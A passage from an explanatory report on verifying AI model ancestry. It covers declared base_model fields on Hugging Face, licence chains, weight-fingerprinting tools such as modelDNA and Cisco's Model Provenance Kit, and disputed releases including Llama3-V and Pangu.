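If the file for heron-7b-chat matches the `sha256` line, the customer has the file that the record describes. The line covers only `model.safetensors`, so somebody could change the tokenizer, settings or template without causing a mismatch. The match is much better evidence if the customer got the record from Fenmoor with the contract, rather than from the server that supplied the file.

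The `publisher` line is only typed text, with no signature in the record to support it. Fenmoor could let customers check it by signing the whole folder and naming the signing account in the contract, for example `releases@fenmoor.example`. A successful check would then show that someone in control of that account had approved these exact files. Customers would still rely on the contract to link the account to the company, and on Fenmoor to keep the account secure.

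Neither the hash nor the signature is evidence that the rest of the record describes the training accurately. If Fenmoor had downloaded tern-7b, renamed it and signed it without any fine-tuning, the hash would still match and the signature would still be valid, because Fenmoor did vouch for those bytes. Even a signed statement about the training would show only that Fenmoor had made the statement. A customer who compared the file's hash with that of tern-7b would discover the copy immediately, unless Fenmoor had changed the hash by re-saving the file.

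## Declared parent models on public hubs

In the record for heron-7b-chat, Fenmoor Labs typed the line `base_model: saltmarsh/tern-7b`, claiming that the model descends from tern-7b. Nothing else in the record helps a customer decide whether the claim is right. The line follows the format of Hugging Face's `base_model` field.

### What the uploader types

On Hugging Face, a full declaration for heron-7b-chat would take two lines at the top of the model card:

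```
base_model: saltmarsh/tern-7b
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The `base_model` line holds the parent's hub ID, made up of an account name and a model name. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more IDs. The `base_model_relation` line gives one of four relations: `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* asks for a parent "if applicable". It also suggests putting quantized copies in separate repositories and linking them to the original through `base_model`.

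If an uploader leaves out a model's relation to its parent, the hub tries to infer it, sometimes wrongly. In the forum thread *Base_model showing up as finetune*, bartowski asked why the hub listed a quantized copy as a fine-tune. Another user guessed that the hub had found no model files to examine, because bartowski kept each quantized version on a separate branch of the repository. Uploaders can override the hub's inference by entering the relation themselves.

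Hugging Face turns each declaration into a link and calls the resulting structure a model tree. The child's uploader alone creates the link, and Hugging Face describes no step in which the parent's publisher confirms it. This means heron-7b-chat would appear among tern-7b's descendants even if Fenmoor had never used tern-7b.

Since May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), users can also turn on a "Base only" filter that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. The filter can hide only models identified as derived, so a fine-tune with no declared parent presumably stays in the results and looks like an original model.

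### What the hub checks

A bug report from October 2024 is a rare record of the hub rejecting a declared parent. In *Trainer.push_to_hub() with PEFT doesn't work*, valayDave (2024) described training an adapter on a model loaded from a local disk. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for making adapters, automatically set `base_model` to the path of a temporary folder on that disk. The hub refused the upload because the path was not a valid model ID.

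Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a function that runs the hub's validation rules on a card. Neither source mentions comparing the child's weights with the parent's. The hub would presumably have accepted valayDave's upload even if the field had contained an unrelated model's ID. Cisco also complains that on hubs in general, a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy.

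Entries that software fills in are still more reliable than typed ones, as long as the software records the right thing. PEFT took its value from the model that the script had loaded. The transformers library often leaves a similar trace in a model's settings file, `config.json`. The file for a chatbot called rockchatbot, for example, contains the line `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`, which identifies the probable parent. An outsider who finds `base_model` empty can look there, though anyone can edit the settings file too.

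The hub could also run a simple check on upload dates, since a parent should normally be older than its child. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that the dates fit this order in 99.73% of more than 400,000 declared relationships. The hub could review the remaining thousand or so, although a publisher who deletes a parent and uploads it again creates the same pattern.

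The other check uses the number type of a model's tensors, which usually shows whether somebody has quantized the model. Horwitz and colleagues found models wrongly labeled "quantized" and quantized models without that label. Both checks can expose a careless entry, but neither can identify the true parent.

### How other people propose corrections

Anyone who notices that a model's parent is missing can open a pull request, a proposed edit that the model's publisher can accept or reject. In the pull request *add base model metadata*, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, proposed a parent for somebody else's model, and another user merged the change. The model's page then shows the parent as though the publisher had entered it, and visitors have to open the edit history to find out who proposed it.

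Hugging Face also organized volunteers to add missing parent models in bulk. For the *base model sprint*, it gave them a list of models with no declared parent and asked them to search each model's card for clues, then open a pull request explaining their reasoning. Volunteers who are unsure are asked to leave the model alone or check with its author. This seems right, because declaring the wrong parent can attach the wrong licence terms to a model.

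A blank parent field is sometimes correct. The volunteers' list includes Llama-3-Groq-8B-Tool-Use, whose name suggests an obvious parent, but it also includes Qwen2-7B, a base model with no parent to declare.

### How many models name a parent

Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models name a parent. An undated count by *Base model explorer*, a tool hosted on Hugging Face, was somewhat higher, at 37.61% of about 889,000 models. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Horwitz and colleagues for the claim that more than 60% of models have no documented parent. However, Horwitz and colleagues mostly use "over 60%" for the share of models with no documentation at all, and in an appendix they also use it for the unknown part of the family graph.

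The share of models that have a card is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Horwitz and colleagues say that over 50% of models have no card. Laufer and colleagues requested the card for each of their 1.86 million models and found that about a third had none. The two groups took their snapshots at different times and may have counted very short cards differently. The shortest card that Laufer and colleagues found was 11 characters long.

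The totals behind these percentages include models that developers trained from scratch, and nobody knows how many, so none of the percentages shows what share of uploaders failed to declare a parent. To measure that share, somebody would have to establish the true ancestry of a random sample of models and compare it with the declared parents.

The family graphs that researchers build from the field are also more processed than they look. Horwitz and colleagues started with 1.3 million models and linked those that named one another. They then inspected the 800 largest groups by hand to fill in missing parents. To test methods for recovering lost links, they dropped every model with no declared relatives, leaving about 400,000. A method that works well on that set may do worse on undocumented models.

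Declared links are most useful for comparing licences. Laufer and colleagues found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. Most changes were to less restrictive terms. The Gemma licence, for example, restricts how people may use a model. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

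Some of these changes may be legitimate, for instance if the parent's publisher gave permission. Readers can see the changes because the uploaders declared the parent models. If a model has no declared parent, readers have nothing to compare its licence with.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in some of the missing metadata automatically in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. Their January 2025 snapshot has 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below its header, so an export may have cut it short. They kept the 317,133 language models that had a task label and a readable settings file. More than half of the licence and relation labels were empty.

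Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five kinds of missing label, including the licence and the method the developer used to make the model, from only the model's tags and the names of the settings in its `config.json`. Filling in labels for 167,089 models raised the number of chains they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788, and by licence from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with an incompatible step rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%.

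The classifiers do not predict the parent's name, so they cannot fill in a missing parent in a chain. They also learned the methods from keywords in model names, tags and cards, so high accuracy partly reflects agreement with what uploaders usually write. The predicted licences need even more caution because only the rights holder can grant a licence, though a prediction might help a reviewer decide where to look.

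### Missing, mistaken and false entries

A developer may leave the `base_model` field blank because they trained the model from scratch, forgot the field, named the parent only in the text of the card, or wanted to hide the parent. A blank field is therefore not evidence of dishonesty. For this reason, Bin Adil and Aamir's weight-comparison tool reports an inconsistency only when the uploader has named a parent and the weights strongly contradict the claim.

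Mistaken entries are often mundane. The publisher of the Lemma models corrected a relation from `quantized` to `finetune` in *docs*, a change note by Snider Virgil. The note traces the family back to Google's Gemma 4 through what seems to be a copy under another account, and the publisher also labels that copy a fine-tune. None of the four relations describes an unchanged copy, so even a careful uploader has to choose one that doesn't fit.

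An entry can also be correct when the uploader types it but break later if the parent is removed. Of 33,870 root models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had disappeared from the hub. The removal of one of them, Runway's repository for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, broke 3,038 references. A reader who followed those links would find no parent and no licence.

An incorrect entry is dishonest only if the publisher knew it was wrong. Comparing weights can show that a declared parent is wrong, but not why the publisher named it. To determine that, investigators need other evidence, such as the history of the code or the publisher's explanation.

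### Three disputed releases

In May 2024, three student developers released Llama3-V, a model that could read images as well as text, and presented it as their own work built on Meta's Llama 3. Users soon noticed that its code and settings closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese group OpenBMB, with some of the names changed. OpenBMB's researchers then tested both models on ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips. They had prepared training images of these characters but had not released them. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made similar mistakes.

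Two of the developers apologized, said that the third had written the code, and withdrew the model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the model as "substantially copied" from the OpenBMB model. An accurate `base_model` entry would have disclosed the relationship, but the hub would not have detected an inaccurate one. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 is built on Llama 3, so an entry naming only Llama 3 would have identified a real ancestor but omitted the immediate parent.

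The dispute over Reflection 70B was mainly about performance. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company HyperWrite, announced the model as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B and called it the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce the scores. Users who compared its weights with Meta's reported that the model looked closer to the older Llama 3 than to Llama 3.1. Shumer first blamed a faulty upload and later apologized for announcing the model too early. His partner on the project, the data company Glaive, published an account in October attributing some of the inflated scores to a bug in its testing code.

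In this case, the declared parent was a specific claim that people could test using only the public weights. The test could not have exposed the main problem, because a model can have the parent its publisher names and still perform far worse than advertised.

The software company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. A user then found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5" in the traffic from Cursor's servers, which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi, said most of the computing had gone into its own further training, and called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorized commercial arrangement.

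I think a parent field would have helped most in this case, because Cursor seems to have been willing to name the parent once people asked. But Cursor sells access to Composer 2 without publishing the weights, so the model has no hub page with such a field, and outsiders could not compare the weights. They learned about Kimi from a stray identifier, which would have been weak evidence if Cursor had denied the connection.

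### How one blank field hides a whole branch

Suppose that tern-7b's licence permits only research, and that other people have built on heron-7b-chat. All the accounts and models below are invented:

```
saltmarsh/tern-7b                      research only
  fenmoor/heron-7b-chat                apache-2.0
    brightwell/heron-support           apache-2.0
      quay/heron-support-gguf          apache-2.0   (quantized)
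      quay/heron-mix                   apache-2.0   (merged with osprey-7b)
```

If Fenmoor declares tern-7b as a parent model, anyone can see that a research-only model has a child under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. A lawyer who starts from the quantized copy can find the license conflict in three steps.

Suppose Fenmoor leaves the field blank while the other uploaders fill theirs in correctly. The hub then shows heron-7b-chat as the root of its own family. The lawyer follows the links to it, finds an Apache 2.0 license and no parent listed, and has no reason to look further. All four derived models have lost their connection to tern-7b, although three of them have accurate entries. The merge is particularly misleading because it still shows a path to osprey-7b's root, so its ancestry looks complete.

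The blank field doesn't cancel tern-7b's licence terms. Whether those terms bind people using models further down the tree depends on the licence and the law, but nobody reading the tree would know to ask. One accepted pull request filling in the field on heron-7b-chat would reconnect the whole branch.

Longer chains are more likely to be missing a link. If uploaders independently declared nine out of ten parents, a chain with five links would be complete only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Horwitz and colleagues found that over 5% of the language models in their graph were at least five links from the root, and Laufer and colleagues found chains of nearly 40 generations. Both counts include only declared links, so some real chains are probably longer.

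The effect of a missing parent declaration also depends on which model lacks it. In IBM's Granite 3.1 family, which Laufer and colleagues mapped, the base model had 18 children, but only two of them had children of their own. If either of those two didn't declare its parent, the family tree would lose that model and all its descendants, whereas an omission by one of the other 16 would remove only that model.

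### Testing Fenmoor's declaration

A customer can start testing `base_model: saltmarsh/tern-7b` by opening that address on the hub. The model should exist, and its upload date should normally be earlier than heron-7b-chat's. Its layers and tensor shapes should also match, apart from changes such as an enlarged vocabulary, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change them. A large mismatch is a good reason to question the entry, but a match is weak support because many independently trained models share a design. The customer should also read tern-7b's licence, since heron-7b-chat's record has no licence field.

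The entry also does not say how heron-7b-chat relates to its parent, so it could be a fine-tune or a renamed copy. It names a repository but not a version. Saltmarsh may have replaced the weights since Fenmoor downloaded them, or a stranger may have taken over an abandoned account name. The customer should ask Fenmoor for the commit ID of the checkpoint it used.

If that version is still available, the customer can download it and compare its weights with heron-7b-chat's. None of the earlier checks tests the claim of descent itself.

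## Fingerprints computed from a model's weights

Anyone with the weights of both heron-7b-chat and tern-7b can test Fenmoor's claim that one descends from the other. Fine-tuning changes a model's file hashes, so the test requires a model fingerprint.

### Why descendants resemble their parents

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Llama-2-7b with Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a community fine-tune, and measured a similarity of 0.9998 on a scale where identical weights score 1. HuRef, a fingerprinting method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, relies on the same fact. They treated a model's weights as a single vector and found that neither fine-tuning nor training on human feedback changed its direction much.

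A close match between two models' weights is evidence of a shared origin because separately trained models almost certainly have different weights, even if they behave alike. Training starts from random numbers, and a model can store the same behaviour in a vast number of arrangements. For example, each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping two of them together with their connections changes the file without changing any output.

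Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why even long further training leaves the original arrangement in place. Training moves weights in directions that reduce the model's errors. Swapping units or rotating the model's internal coordinates doesn't affect the errors, so training does not push the weights in those directions. A descendant therefore keeps the arrangement its parent happened to start with. This argument is exact only for an idealized form of training, and AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, does not fully meet its assumptions. But Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches after trillions of tokens of further training.

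The random start matters so much that two models trained separately from the same random numbers can look related. Zhang and Goldstein count such a pair as related, but under Cisco's rule the two models are independent because neither developer used the other's trained weights.

### Comparing weights with a cosine

The simplest comparison takes the weights at the same positions in two models and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

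```
                      a1*b1 + a2*b2 + ... + an*bn
cos(a, b) = -------------------------------------------------
            sqrt(a1² + ... + an²) * sqrt(b1² + ... + bn²)
```

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that four weights, scaled up to whole numbers, have these values in three of the invented models:

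```
tern-7b           3   -1    2   -4
heron-7b-chat     3   -2    2   -4
osprey-7b         2    4    1    1
```

For tern-7b and heron-7b-chat, the top of the fraction is 9 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 31. The bottom is √30 × √33, or about 31.5, so the cosine is 0.985. For tern-7b and osprey-7b, the top is 6 − 4 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is also 0.

Four numbers are too few to show that two models are related, because unrelated lists that short often have a high cosine by chance. With half a million random numbers, the cosine would typically differ from zero by only about 0.001. Real models trained by separate teams can score much higher. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured a cosine of 0.089 between Llama-2 7B and OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing what unrelated models usually score.

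### How modelDNA works

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, their weight-comparison tool, in July 2026. For a model with seven billion weights, it takes about two minutes to read 100 to 300 MB of the roughly 15 GB total. It uses the tensor positions in the safetensors header to request only the parts it needs.

modelDNA samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each large matrix, or about 524,000 weights per matrix. It chooses their positions using a fixed seed and the matrix's role, layer and size, not the weights' values. It therefore samples two models with the same matrix shapes at the same positions, which the cosine comparison requires.

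The usual conversion from safetensors to GGUF reorders some rows in Llama-type models, so modelDNA reverses the reordering. It also converts the quantized values back to ordinary numbers. In a test on a quantized copy of Mistral-7B, it read 149 MB and found a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines four signals, all from earlier research:

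| Signal | What modelDNA measures | What it tends to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Layer curves | How widely the weights in each matrix spread around their average, layer by layer | Fine-tuning and long further training |
| Small vectors | Scaling factors and biases that sit between the large matrices | Heavy training |
| Weight samples | Cosine between weights at matching positions | Fine-tuning |
| Spectra | Each sampled matrix's 32 largest singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions | Reordered or rotated weights |

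A logistic model then multiplies each of the four similarities by a fixed factor, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. None of the factors can be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability. If a similarity is missing, for example because the two models have matrices of different shapes, the tool fills in the average value for unrelated models. This makes it less likely to flag unrelated models as related, but more likely to miss models that are related.

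Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error their tool can make, so it often gives no verdict. It reports a relationship only when the probability is 0.90 or higher, and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive. It also reports a tie when two base models from the same family score within 0.03 of each other. For instance, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B may match versions 0.1 and 0.3 almost equally well.

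Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the logistic model to small artificial models they had generated, so a score of 0.94 does not mean that 94% of such matches are real. They advise users to rely on the ranking and the thresholds instead of the probabilities.

modelDNA is also better at finding the parent than at naming the relationship. Nous-Hermes had changed so little that the tool labelled it a quantized copy instead of a fine-tune. The opposite mistake can happen with a copy that somebody has quantized to four bits or fewer, because the rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does.

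### What 13 correct matches and no false ones show

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose parents are named in technical reports, release notes or other documentation from the organizations involved. They could not use Hugging Face's `base_model` field to identify the parents, since the tool is meant to check that field. They compared each model with eight candidate bases, and left two of the 15 out of the main score because they expected the tool to abstain on them.

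modelDNA ranked the true parent first for all 13 remaining models. None of its 107 comparisons between models from different families reached the 0.90 threshold. The lowest probability for a true match was 0.94, and the highest for a false one was 0.66. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no result fell in the inconclusive band, but 0.66 is inside it, so the tool would have labelled at least one unrelated pair "suggestive".

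If the comparisons were independent, zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false-match rate of up to about 2.8% between unrelated models. With a true false-match rate of p, the chance of seeing no false matches would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.028.

The real rate may be far lower, because 2.8% is only the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out. But the true upper limit is probably higher than 2.8%, because the comparisons reused the same 13 models and eight bases and so contain less information than 107 independent pairs would. By the same calculation, the 13 correct matches are consistent with a detection rate as low as 79%.

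The error rate matters much more for a hub that scans every upload than for a customer checking Fenmoor's claim. The customer makes one comparison, and a 2.8% risk of error may be acceptable alongside other evidence. The hub would compare each upload with the 37 base models in modelDNA's database, so scanning only 2,700 uploads could involve 100,000 comparisons, though the tool would rule out some of them immediately because the models have different numbers of layers.

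### Recovering the recipe of a merge

modelDNA can often work out how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Since the tool samples every model at the same positions, averaging the parents' weights also averages their samples, in the same proportions.

Finding the proportions is harder than it sounds, because the parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base and their weights are almost identical. An ordinary regression cannot tell them apart reliably. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the proportions to add up to one. With two parents, A and B, the merge is then A plus some fraction β of the difference between them:

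```
merge ≈ (1 - β)*A + β*B        so        merge - A ≈ β*(B - A)
```

This removes the large part that the parents share and leaves only what distinguishes them. Suppose that three sampled weights have these values:

```
parent A       30     -10      20
parent B       32     -14      20
merge          30.6   -11.2    20.1
```

The cosine between A and B is 0.996, so they are hard to distinguish directly. Their difference, B − A, is (2, −4, 0), and the merge differs from A by (0.6, −1.2, 0.1). Least squares chooses the β that makes the remaining error as small as possible. To find it, multiply the two differences position by position, add up the results, and divide by the squared length of B − A:

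```
β = (0.6*2 + 1.2*4 + 0.1*0) / (2² + 4² + 0²) = 6 / 20 = 0.3
```

The merge is therefore 70% A and 30% B. The extra 0.1 in the third position is noise, such as rounding error, and doesn't affect the answer here.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merges whose authors published their recipes. One author combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, whose author varied the proportions from layer to layer, the estimates for the attention matrices (the part of each layer that relates words to one another) were off by at most 0.048.

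Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even when the model is not a merge, so modelDNA measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it adds the others. For NeuralPipe this was 78%. A model that is not a merge can reach about 25% by chance, so modelDNA requires at least 30% to classify a model as a merge. The three-parent merge reached only 21.9%, partly because two of its parents were very similar, and modelDNA labelled the result ambiguous even though the proportions it estimated were almost exactly right.

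The user also has to supply the possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool a model's grandparents but not its actual parent, it assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than a recipe.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool that the company released in 2026, covers more base models than modelDNA, about 150. It works in two stages. The first compares the models' architectures, such as the number of layers and the sizes of the matrices, using only their settings files. If the architectures are identical, the kit classifies the models as related within milliseconds. Otherwise it goes on to the second stage, where it loads the weights and computes five signals:

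- Embedding anchors: the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The kit checks whether a chosen set of tokens has the same pattern of similarities in both models.
- Embedding lengths: how the sizes of those lists vary across the vocabulary, which partly reflects how often each token appeared in training.
- Normalization layers: the cosine between small scaling vectors, which fine-tuning barely changes.
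- Layer energy: the overall size of the weights in each layer, compared as a curve.
- Weight values: a cosine between corresponding layers. Cisco's announcement describes a direct comparison of weights, while the kit's documentation describes a comparison of statistics computed for each layer.

The kit combines these signals into a weighted average. If it can't compute one, it gives the others more weight, so it reaches conclusions from partial evidence more readily than modelDNA does. It reports the similarity of the models' vocabularies but doesn't include it in the average, because independent models such as StableLM and Pythia sometimes use the same tokenizer.

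Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and the kit misclassified four of them. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which correspond to three related pairs missed and one unrelated pair matched. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. Such changes could explain the missed pairs, but they would be a strange explanation for the false match, since Cisco had labelled that pair unrelated.

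One false match in 56 pairs is a rate of 1.8%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, by the calculation used for modelDNA.

### Does the same architecture mean the same origin?

The kit's first stage is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own account of the problem. Cisco writes in the announcement that models with identical architectures "can be confidently classified as related", but also that a settings file "cannot tell whether the weights were copied from another model or trained independently". Cisco's provenance rule also excludes shared architecture as a sign of descent.

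In version 1.0.0 of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, according to its documentation, a close enough match between two models' architectures sets the final score by itself, and the kit reports a "Confirmed Match". The weight score decides the result only if the architectures do not match closely. If a developer copied Llama's settings file and trained a new model from random weights, the kit would apparently still report a confirmed match with Llama.

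Cisco reports that the kit correctly identified Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA as unrelated. Presumably a minor setting differs between their files, which sent the pair to the second stage. If so, the correct result depended on a detail that has little to do with ancestry.

The first stage is still a sensible way to search for candidates, because many people who reuse an architecture also reuse the weights. But treating its result as a final verdict risks the false accusations that Cisco's standard of evidence is designed to avoid. Users can guard against this by checking the weight signals, which the kit lists separately when it compares two models. Chang and colleagues ranked models by the weight score alone in their study of Nemotron and Qwen.

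### Centered residual signatures

In August 2026 Thakur and Khoury proposed a fingerprint based on pairs of matrices. Most language models consist of a series of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. Inside a block, one matrix, W_in, turns the input into hidden units, and another, W_out, turns those into the correction. Multiplying the two gives a d × d matrix M, where d is the width of the model's internal representation. The order in which a file lists the hidden units does not affect M.

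Training concentrates M along its diagonal, and this happens in related and unrelated models alike. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average diagonal value, which leaves a remainder R:

```
M = W_out * W_in
R = M - (tr(M) / d) * I
```

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A tiny example with d = 2:

```
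M = [ -3   1 ]      tr(M) / d = -4 / 2 = -2      R = [ -1   1 ]
    [  0  -1 ]                                       [  0   1 ]
```

The method then treats each R as a list of numbers and computes its cosine with the R of the matching block in the other model. The final score is the average over all L blocks:

```
score(A, B) = (1/L) * [ cos(R1 of A, R1 of B) + ... + cos(RL of A, RL of B) ]
```

An algorithm matches the blocks of the two models, so their order can differ, but both models must have the same number of blocks and the same width.

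Among small models that Thakur and Khoury trained independently, subtracting the diagonal reduced the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015. They also tested 45 pairs of these models. The lowest-scoring descendant, from which they had removed 70% of the weights, scored 0.855, while no unrelated model scored above 0.004. Students distilled from a model scored about 0.002 against their teacher.

For a more realistic test, they compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models. Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, two ordinary fine-tunes, scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama-7B, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The other seven, trained independently with the same basic dimensions, all scored close to zero. The paper's text puts all seven below 0.00005, but its table gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. The discrepancy hardly matters, because CodeLlama's score is 840 times the larger figure.

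### What seven unrelated models can prove

Thakur and Khoury also explain how to turn a score into a p-value, the probability of getting a score at least this high if the models were unrelated. They rank the suspect model against n models that are known to be independent:

```
p = (1 + number of independent models scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)
```

If the suspect scores higher than all seven independent models, the p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, the lowest possible with seven models. If the suspect were also unrelated, each of the eight models would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the suspect would come first one time in eight. Vicuna and CodeLlama get the same p-value despite their very different scores, because the formula uses only the ranking.

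The common 5% standard would require 19 independent models with a compatible architecture, and a 1% standard would require 99. Few architectures have that many. The seven models used here include two versions of OpenLLaMA and two of Baichuan, which may not be fully independent.

The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is much stronger evidence than a p-value of 1/8 suggests, but putting a probability on it requires an assumption about how the scores of unrelated models vary. Zhang and Goldstein assume that the weights of unrelated models have random orientations, and calculate the probability that chance would align them as closely as the weights of the two models being tested. Their method needs no comparison models and can produce extremely small p-values. A small p-value rules out chance, but it does not show how the two models came to share their weights.

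These scores also don't show which model came first. Swapping A and B leaves the score unchanged, so 0.996 would be equally consistent with Vicuna descending from Llama-2, Llama-2 descending from Vicuna, or both descending from a third model. Ordinary cosine similarity has the same limitation. In work on model-tree recovery that began in 2024, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen used distances between the weights of many models, along with assumptions about how families are structured, to reconstruct whole trees with a direction for each link. For a single pair, investigators need other evidence, such as upload dates, saved hashes or training logs.

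### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model, which Huawei had presented as its own work, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that has several alternative versions of some layers and uses only a few of them for each token. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying its weights and training the result further.

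The evidence came from layer curves, the signal that modelDNA later adopted. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices in every layer. They adjusted the resulting four curves for each model to a common scale and compared them. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they examined had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

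They also checked a known case of upcycling, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, and found that its curves remained close to those of its parent, Qwen-1.8B. This shows that the pattern can survive upcycling, which they accused Huawei of using.

The correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than the range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9. Models of different sizes in the same family usually don't share weights, so a similar training method might be enough to produce a correlation nearly as high as Pangu's. Twelve models also give only 66 pairs, too few to show how often independent developers would reach 0.927 by coincidence. Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of possibly fabricating parts of its technical report, which a correlation can't establish.

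Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the company acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had licensed and labelled properly. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

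The accusers had also pointed to a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but much weaker evidence about where the weights came from, because developers often use another team's code to train their own models.

Later tests of the measure gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it identified 99.2% of related pairs on LeaFBench, a public benchmark, and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that it gave high scores to models with a shared base but often could not distinguish independent models from different-sized members of the same series. Their own measure computes nearly the same quantity from more of each layer's matrices, and separated those two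 groups better.

These results make a correlation of 0.927 a good reason to investigate, but they do not establish how Huawei made Pangu. Where the matrices have the same shape, comparing individual weights directly would be more informative, because two teams that train in similar ways could plausibly get similar curves but should not get the same weights.

Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. That seems too strong, because Huawei had released the model openly and the calculation is simple. It was harder to decide what a score of 0.927 meant. Bin Adil and Aamir learned from this, and modelDNA now shows the typical scores of unrelated models next to every result.

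### What weight comparison misses

None of these methods can detect distillation into a student model whose weights start out random, so a developer may still have relied heavily on someone else's model even if a comparison finds no match.

Changing the number of layers causes a different problem, because the descendant contains its parent's weights but the tools can't match its layers to the parent's. SOLAR-10.7B's developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA reported "no match" with a note about the layer counts, and someone who read only the verdict could easily conclude that the model was original. Centered residual signatures cannot compare such a pair. Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter model's curves to the length of the longer model's, which makes a comparison possible but assumes that the weights change smoothly from layer to layer.

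A database search can find only parent models that are in the database, and none of these tools works without access to the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that someone who disguises a model can defeat even fingerprints that researchers had considered robust.

### Comparing heron-7b-chat with tern-7b

The customer can compare the weights of heron-7b-chat with those of the version of tern-7b that Fenmoor says it used. For an ordinary fine-tune, the cosine between corresponding weights should be close to 1. The customer can also try other versions of tern-7b, because Fenmoor might have started from one of those and named the wrong version.

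A cosine near zero would cast serious doubt on Fenmoor's claim, if the tool read both files correctly and matched the right layers. The customer should ask Fenmoor for an explanation before assuming dishonesty, since someone may have uploaded the wrong file.

A perfect match would suggest that heron-7b-chat is a re-saved copy of tern-7b, with no fine-tuning. But modelDNA reads only a sample, so the customer would need to download both models in full to be sure that no weight had changed.

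## Fingerprints computed from a model's outputs

A customer needs both files to compare the weights of heron-7b-chat and tern-7b. If Fenmoor kept the heron-7b-chat file private and sold access over the internet, the customer could only send the model prompts and study its replies. Outputs are also the main evidence when nobody copied any weights, as in distillation. Descendants often behave like their parents, but models can behave alike for other reasons.

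### What a tester can see

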